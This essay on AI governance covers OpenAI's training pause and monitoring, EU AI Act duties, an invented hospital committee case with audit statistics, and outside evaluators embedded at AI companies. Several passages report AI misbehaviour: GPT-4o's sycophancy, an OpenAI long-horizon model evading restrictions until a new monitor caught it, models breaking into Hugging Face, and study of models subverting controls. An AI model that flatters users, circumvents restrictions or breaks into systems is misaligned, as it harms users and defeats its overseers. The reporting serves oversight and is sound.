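On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller ones to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable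 as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored work.

Demanding proof of safety is easier during development, because no patient or customer loses a service while the company looks for it. But the company pays for the delay and also judges the proof. Days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, who expects the length and rigour of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour from inside the company.

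A hospital can stop a system immediately for some problems and keep it running during an investigation for others. The system should stop at once if it has exceeded its permissions, if it is running in a version or on a ward that nobody approved, or if it might be doing irreversible harm. After a weaker warning sign, a system with good evidence of benefit can keep running for up to ten working days while staff investigate. If they haven't explained the sign by then, the system stops, which gives them a reason to finish the investigation.

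The burden of proof also depends on the voting rule. The hospital's charter lets two objections block a new deployment. If stopping a running system took a majority of four, it would be much harder to stop a system under suspicion than to block one that nobody had used yet. After a trigger, two objections should be enough to end or limit the approval.

### What EU law requires

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a deployer such as a hospital must suspend use of a high-risk system if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk even when staff follow its instructions. It doesn't need proof. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first.

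According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the act borrows the term "risk" from EU product law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose, so not every false alarm counts as one. The act requires deployers to suspend use of "that system" and doesn't mention turning it off only at night. A hospital could argue that a partial suspension is enough if it removes the risk, but it should put that argument to the authority when it reports the problem. Article 26 also doesn't specify when use may resume, so the hospital needs its own test for when to restart the system.

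The provider has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 20*. If it has reason to think that its system breaks the act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk, and tell the authorities. The provider could therefore lawfully disable the alert without advance notice, so the ward needs a fallback it can use immediately.

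National authorities can also intervene. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it must order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system, as described on the European Commission's *Article 79* page. Articles 20 and 26 will apply when the act's other high-risk duties do. Article 79 is in the chapter that took effect in August 2026, so the legal doubt about incident reports also applies to it.

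### Gathering the evidence

Investigators should start with the approval record and list what has changed since the vote. They then need the version history, the logs, recent figures for each group of patients, and an estimate of what the ward would lose without the alert. The vendor holds some of this, and Liu and Liu want contracts to guarantee access to it. They also want contracts to set deadlines for investigating faults and to let the hospital pause or disable the software, return to an earlier version where feasible, and end the contract. A hospital that can't get the essential terms should record the gap and either restrict the system's use or refuse the system.

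An approval record should include staff's doubts even if every measurement looks good. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing to update GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

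By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a delay of a few days exposed many people to the problem.

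OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch as "the wrong call". The company promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even if testers' judgment was the only evidence of them and user trials looked good. It also suspected that several changes that had each seemed beneficial had together caused the sycophancy.

OpenAI's user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A good result is evidence against a complaint only if the test could have detected the problem described in the complaint. Before the hospital's committee sets aside a nurse's report because the accuracy figures are normal, someone should check whether those figures would have changed if the nurse were right.

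### Five outcomes and a new record

Liu and Liu list five possible results of a review.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The reasons for approval still hold. | A low monthly count was due to chance. |
| Modify | A change to the settings or conditions solves the problem. | The warning score goes up from 0.65 to 0.70. |
| Restrict | The fault affects only some patients, hours or functions. | Day shifts only |
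| Suspend | The fault may be serious, but somebody can probably repair it. | Off until the laboratory feed works again |
| Withdraw | A repair is unlikely, or the expected benefit never appeared. | The alert finds no patients whom nurses wouldn't have found anyway. |

A committee should record its reasons for continuing an approval as well as for withdrawing one, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to repeat the work. A suspension should have a date on which it becomes a withdrawal unless the system has passed its restart test. Without that date, the system could stay off indefinitely without anyone deciding to withdraw it, or be switched back on after people have forgotten why it was suspended.

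In the new record, the committee should name the record being replaced, state what it has learned, and repeat the entries that still apply. The hospital should keep the old record unchanged, because a later investigator may need to know what the committee believed at the time. The chief medical officer has to sign again, since the earlier signature covered a different risk.

Amsterdam's public documents show how easily a withdrawal can be poorly recorded. The Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as Smart Check's end date, Groot Wassink announced the stop in November, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. These could be three separate steps, but the register doesn't include an explanation. Its entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but after the city's last update in September 2025 it still listed as advantages that the model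 treated groups more equally than caseworkers did and judged applications better, both of which the pilot contradicted. An official in another city who found only that entry would have little reason not to try the same approach.

### Deciding when a system can restart

The committee should set the restart test when it suspends the system, because a few weeks later people will be tired of the extra manual checks and may accept a mediocre result. The test should require the system to meet a standard, not just set a waiting period. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued similarly about the August pause that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not just a fixed delay.

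OpenAI used such a test earlier in 2026. It had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and it sometimes got around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI then paused access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed but doesn't date the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company reacted.

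OpenAI staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long sessions. They also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless when the sequence was not. To check the monitor, they recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

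Replaying old failures is a sensible minimum, but OpenAI published no figure for "considerably more" and graded the remaining failures itself. It also acknowledged that a model may not repeat the same action in a replay. Ten clean replays would happen by luck about 0.1% of the time if a fault appears in half of all replays, but 35% of the time if it appears in a tenth of them. Replays also can't reveal new kinds of failure, so the system should return with limited access and close monitoring, as this one did.

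A restart decision should also cover other systems with the same weakness. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, one day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In August it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools.

### The hospital alert after a vendor update

The hospital's alert goes live on 18 January 2027. On 2 June, the hospital receives version 4.3 from the vendor. On Ward 4's stored records, the new version gives 212 alerts, of which 64 are correct. It passes the test that the committee approved in advance for routine updates, so the data scientist installs it on all four wards without a committee vote.

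In June, Ward 4 gets 300 alerts and only 57 are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.19. The stricter limit for 300 alerts is 66 correct. The other three wards have similar results. The figures are ready on 7 July and reach the chair on 8 July. The chief medical officer had accepted 140 false alarms a month on each ward, but Ward 4 had 243. From the evening of 8 July, the chief medical officer turns the alert off at night, and nurses begin extra checks by hand.

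The deputy data scientist leads the inquiry because the data scientist installed the update. The deputy finds that the stored records include laboratory results that came back hours after the software would have scored the patient. On the wards, the software has to work without these results, and version 4.3 treats a missing result as a sign of danger. The test could not have revealed this. The alert still finds nearly as many sick patients as before, but nurses get about 100 more false alarms per ward. At night in June, nurses acted on only two-thirds of the correct alerts.

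The committee meets on 12 July. Five members would let the alert run on all shifts because it still finds the patients it is meant to find. The night nurse and the patient-safety officer object to using it at night, and two objections are enough to stop that. Only the patient-safety officer votes against daytime use, which the night nurse accepts because the wards have more staff then.

The vendor can restore version 4.2.1 by 14 July, and some members want to run it at night immediately. But in May, only 46 of that version's 200 alerts on Ward 4 were correct, which the data scientist had attributed to chance. The committee decides to test the version on June's data. Staff will feed it the data from all four wards in the order it arrived, and clinicians will judge from the notes which alerts were correct. The version will pass if at least 27.5% of its alerts are correct. With about 800 alerts,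 a version with a true rate of 30% would pass about 94% of the time, and one whose true rate had fallen to 25% would pass about 6% of the time.

| Field | Before | New record, 12 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2.1, with routine updates allowed | 4.3 by day until 14 July, then 4.2.1 only |
| Scope | Four wards, all shifts | Four wards, day shifts only |
| Vote | Five for, one against, one abstaining (Ward 4) | All shifts: five for, two against, so blocked. Day shifts: six for, one against. The deputy voted in place of the data scientist. |
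| Residual risk | 140 false alarms a month on each ward | Up to about 120 a month on each ward, all by day, and no warnings at night |
| Restart test for nights | None | At least 27.5% of version 4.2.1's alerts on June's data are correct, and every ward has had four nurses each night since 8 July. |
| Who checks | – | Deputy data scientist for the alerts, staffing office for the nurses |
| If unmet by 30 July | – | The alert goes off on all shifts, and the committee meets again. |
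| Expiry | 1 December on Ward 4, 1 October on the others | Unchanged |

On 20 July, the deputy reports that version 4.2.1 would have given 812 alerts in June, of which 236 (29%) were correct. The staffing office confirms the nurse staffing, and the alert resumes at night on 21 July. The committee doesn't need to meet again because it has already voted on a test that requires no judgment to apply.

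Over 13 nights, the four wards went without about 50 correct warnings and avoided about 210 false alarms. Nurses would probably have missed a third of those correct warnings anyway, and their extra checks may have found some of the patients the rest would have flagged. Turning the alert off at night was reasonable but not obviously right, and the five members who wanted to keep it on had a serious case.

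The committee also changes two rules. Tests on stored records must now use only the data the software would have had at the time, and each new version must run on one ward for two weeks before the others get it. The committee also adds a weekly count of alerts to the monitoring plan, which needs no medical judgment and is available immediately. The four wards normally produce about 187 alerts a week, and a count of 228 or more now triggers a technical check. In June they were producing about 280, so this count would almost certainly have exposed the problem by 9 June, four weeks before the monthly figures did.

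## Checking whether the process works

The hospital's committee fixed its test for vendor updates only after version 4.3 had caused a month of extra false alarms on the wards. An audit can find such weaknesses before they cause trouble. The auditor's hardest task is distinguishing a committee that weighs each proposal from one that approves everything, because both can have tidy minutes and a long list of approved systems.

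### Six measures and what they can hide

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Proposals refused, divided by proposals decided | A low rate fits a lax committee, but also good proposals. Teams may withdraw weak ones before the vote. |
| Conditions closed on time | Conditions met by their original date, divided by conditions due | Staff may file a document that nobody reads, or move the date. |
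| Overdue reviews | Systems whose review is past its date, divided by systems in use | A committee can reach zero by lengthening the intervals or rushing the reviews. |
| Time from trigger to decision | Median days from the event to the vote | Cases still open drop out, and they may be the hardest ones. |
| Deployments without approval | Systems running with no valid approval | The count depends on how hard somebody looks. |
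| Approvals later reversed | Approvals restricted, suspended or withdrawn within two years, divided by approvals given | A low rate fits sound decisions, but also a committee that never looks again. |

The refusal rate alone is weak evidence of whether the process works. Suppose a committee has seven members, each with the same chance of spotting a flaw as in the earlier voting example, and two objections block a proposal. If only two of its 100 proposals are flawed, it refuses about six, most of them sound, and approves fewer than one flawed system on average. If it instead decides by majority and 45 of the 100 proposals are flawed, it still refuses about six but approves 39 flawed systems.

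An auditor learns more by comparing each original proposal with what the committee approved than by counting approvals. The hospital's alert counts as an approval, but the first written vote would have blocked it, and the committee approved it only after requiring four nurses at night. A committee that wants to look busy can add trivial conditions, so the auditor should also check what each condition changed on the ward.

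Continuing conditions are never completed, so they should be counted separately. If the hospital has too few nurses on 15 nights a year, it meets its staffing condition on 96% of nights, whether those 15 nights are spread evenly or all fall in January. But under the hospital's record, only the January cluster would make the approval unsound.

The measured time to a decision depends heavily on when the auditor starts counting. The committee voted on the faulty update four days after its chair received the figures, but 40 days after the hospital received the update. The auditor should report both numbers, because the first measures how quickly the committee acted and the second measures how long patients and nurses lived with the fault.

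The auditor can estimate how many unapproved systems a search has missed by searching again with a different method. Suppose the auditor finds 12 unapproved tools in network records and 10 in invoices, with six on both lists. The invoices included half the tools found in the network records, so they probably included about half of all unapproved tools, which suggests a total of about 20. The two searches found 16 different tools, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. A free chatbot on a nurse's own phone would appear in neither, so the true number is probably higher.

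The auditor should sort withdrawn approvals by cause. If the committee withdraws an approval because it overlooked evidence it had at the time, the original decision was poor, but if it does so because the patient population has since changed, the monitoring worked. The auditor should also follow each year's approvals for the same length of time, since recent ones have had less time to go wrong.

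None of these measures directly tests whether members notice problems. To test this, the auditor could plant a few flawed proposals, with the hospital board's consent. For example, a proposal might rely on trial results from a different version of the software than the vendor would install. Members would know that some proposals each year are tests, but not which ones. A committee that catches 67% of flaws would miss five planted ones in a row only about 0.4% of the time, so five misses would be strong evidence that the committee approves proposals without properly checking them. The flaws have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and each test takes up a place on a crowded agenda, so a hospital might spread five tests over two years.

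### What a clean sample of 30 proves

Suppose an auditor picks 30 approvals at random and finds the required evidence on file for every one. If a share *p* of all approvals lacks that evidence, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.095. So at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

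| Approvals checked | Lacking evidence | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

These figures apply when the sample is drawn from a large number of approvals. The invented hospital has only 60 approved systems, so a sample of 30 covers half of them, and a clean result is consistent with at most four bad files, or about 7%. With so few systems, the auditor might as well check the ten riskiest and sample from the other 50.

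The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the files. If managers choose them, they can pick files they know are clean, so 30 clean files say little about the rest. The auditor should also sample from the approval records to check whether the wards keep to the conditions, and from the software running on the wards to find systems that have no record.

A complete file can still record a wrong decision, as with the hospital's flawed test of version 4.3. The auditor should therefore ask a clinician and a data scientist from elsewhere to read the original evidence for a few of the sampled approvals, without knowing the outcome, and say what they would have decided.

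### What is known about practice

Most of the public evidence about AI companies concerns what they have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected.

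The companies did best on describing their protocols for go/no-go decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and six of those scored 75%. On having a management committee dedicated to risk, the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Meta 25%, Amazon 10% and the other nine zero. G42's score deserves some caution because SaferAI, which conducted the study, had helped write G42's policy.

A company can score zero here and still have a committee. OpenAI scored zero, but got 90% on a separate criterion for its Safety Advisory Group, which advises and doesn't decide. NVIDIA also scored zero, although it sends its riskiest models to an independent committee. The scores for those who would check such bodies are more worrying. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored 0% on internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

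Stelling and colleagues assessed documents and could not observe what companies did. A company would score well for a detailed policy even if it ignored it, and careful habits would not save a company with a short policy from a bad score. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's testing, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The scores are also becoming outdated, since the study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

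Vague promises make conduct even harder to check. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. An auditor can't find a breach of a promise to act "as appropriate", so a committee that wants a useful audit has to write rules specific enough for an auditor to tell when someone has broken them.

Figures for hospitals come closer to measuring what organizations do, but they lack detail. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reports that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only half assess them for bias and two-thirds for accuracy. If both shares describe the same hospitals, between a sixth and a half check for both. The figures don't separate tests before launch from checks afterwards, or tests on a hospital's own patients from tests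 on patients elsewhere. They also exclude chatbots and software that drafts clinical notes, because they cover only predictive models.

Differences in funding explain part of the gap. Hussein and colleagues reviewed published frameworks for governing AI in healthcare and found that most suit large academic hospitals with many specialists. Duke's committee oversaw 52 models when it described its process. For hospitals with fewer resources, Hussein and colleagues propose five levels of maturity, each with its own benchmarks. This is more realistic than a single standard, but a missed alert is just as dangerous for a patient at a small hospital, so a hospital that can't afford to monitor all its systems should probably run fewer of them.

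To calculate US federal agencies' compliance rate for the April 2026 deadline, an auditor would need a list of every high-impact use before the deadline and a record of whether each one met the required practices, got a waiver, stopped or lost its high-impact label. FedScoop's findings, such as the four uses that Veterans Affairs retired or pulled back, aren't enough to calculate that rate.

The last group matters because relabelling can raise the compliance rate without any new testing. If an agency has 20 high-impact uses and 15 comply, the rate is 75%. If it relabels the other five as not high-impact, the rate becomes 100%. Some of those changes may be correct, so the auditor has to read the reasons for them. An agency that has met every required practice has tested its systems, but the tests may have been poor.

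### Reviewers from outside

An organisation's own auditors depend on it for their jobs, so AI companies have started to let outsiders check their processes. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the right executives had received a report before a launch, but wouldn't judge whether launching was wise. This check is still useful, since skipped steps are often the first sign of pressure. It would not have caught the hospital's faulty test, because staff followed the procedure exactly.

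Anthropic also aims to have independent parties review its Risk Reports, and these reviews address the reports' substance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the public version of the February report to change along the lines anticipated in its updated review. This suggests that outside review can affect what a company writes, though it doesn't show that any decision about a model changed.

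According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees in October 2026, so that outsiders would understand its systems nearly as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

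In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A procedural review would miss this sort of finding. A company can be right that its system is safe enough and still be slow to notice that the system has crossed a warning threshold, so an auditor should check the two separately.

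METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to take METR's word for what it showed. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but outsiders can't repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret.

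Redaction rights are still better than the arrangement METR had earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could tell. METR will set its own priorities as it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

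Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms under which staff of the nonprofit research lab get six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

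Some terms of Transluce's review of OpenAI are good enough for a hospital to copy. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full, unredacted findings. Because the committee has no known staff of its own, an independent source of evidence could help it more than any new formal power.

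Critics mostly object that these terms fall short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, its CEO, Sam Altman, said that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

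Von Arx has a strong point about the conversations, because employees can tell an assessor about problems the assessor wouldn't know to look for. Apollo is also limited in what it may do with such a tip. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups without being forced to, but holds that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems a fair reading of the terms.

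OpenAI's principles also include having time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw, but a report published after the repair should still give the date the assessor found the flaw, or readers can't tell how long it lasted.

The hospital in our example could arrange something similar with a neighbouring one. Each year, two of the neighbour's staff would spend a week reading whichever files they chose and talking to any nurse they liked, then send the board an uncensored report. The hospital would do the same for its neighbour. This would cost little, but it would give each hospital a reason to go easy on the other. That incentive would be weaker if three hospitals reviewed each other in a circle, because none would review its own reviewer.

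### Who prepares the evidence

Even when a committee's meetings are in good order, an auditor may have reason to worry about the papers its members read. A dispute at OpenAI raised this question in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web published an article based on that report, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), and later updated it with a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

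The two accounts agree that senior staff in different teams are responsible for different subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The accounts disagree over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had an overall view of the risks, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

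Who combines the specialists' findings matters more to an auditor than the team's name. Specialists may know their own subjects better than a central team would, but they can all miss a danger that spans several subjects. For example, a model that is only moderately good at hacking and at automating research might be dangerous because it can combine the two. The auditor could take a recent decision and ask who wrote the combined assessment, whether that person could have delayed the launch, and whether anyone edited the conclusions before the Safety Advisory Group read them. OpenAI's answers to these questions are not public.

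The hospital has a smaller version of the problem. Its data scientist ran the silent trial, designed the test for updates and installed the update that went wrong. Nobody suggests bad faith, but until the deputy took over the inquiry, every paper the committee received about the alert's accuracy came from the data scientist.

### Paperwork, delay and changed decisions

The process delays the launch of useful systems. In the 48 days between the committee's vote and the alert's launch, the ward went without about 95 correct warnings. Many managers would say that the process also produces paperwork, and that the audit only adds more paperwork and delay.

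The benefits of committees are harder to establish. The best public evidence is a handful of cases, such as the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested and the University of Michigan hospital's pause of its sepsis alerts. These cases suggest that committees sometimes change what happens, but we can't tell from them what would have happened without a committee. A hospital without one might also have switched off an alert that was overwhelming its nurses.

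Amsterdam's welfare algorithm supports the sceptics' case. Three reviewers approved it, and the only group that objected could only advise. The project stopped because a pilot produced poor results. On this evidence, a committee probably does the most good when it can require a trial before launch and action on the results, and meetings that produce neither new data nor a changed plan are hard to justify.

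A hospital can collect better evidence about its own committee with little effort. Before each review, the people proposing a system write down exactly what they would launch, where and when. Afterwards, an outside clinician compares that plan with the approved version and judges whether the difference matters to patients. The hospital can then calculate how many hours the committee spends per important change. Suppose the committee meets twelve times a year and each meeting takes 28 hours of members' time, for a total of 336 hours. That is about 37 hours per important change if the committee makes nine in the year, or 336 if it makes only one.

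Even 336 hours could be justified if the one change prevented a death. Some changes will be for the worse, and the clinician should count those too. The comparison is most useful for deciding which steps to drop. If reviews of dictation software have changed nothing in two years, and the reviewers also missed the planted flaws, the hospital should hand those reviews to one person and use the committee's time for systems like the alert.
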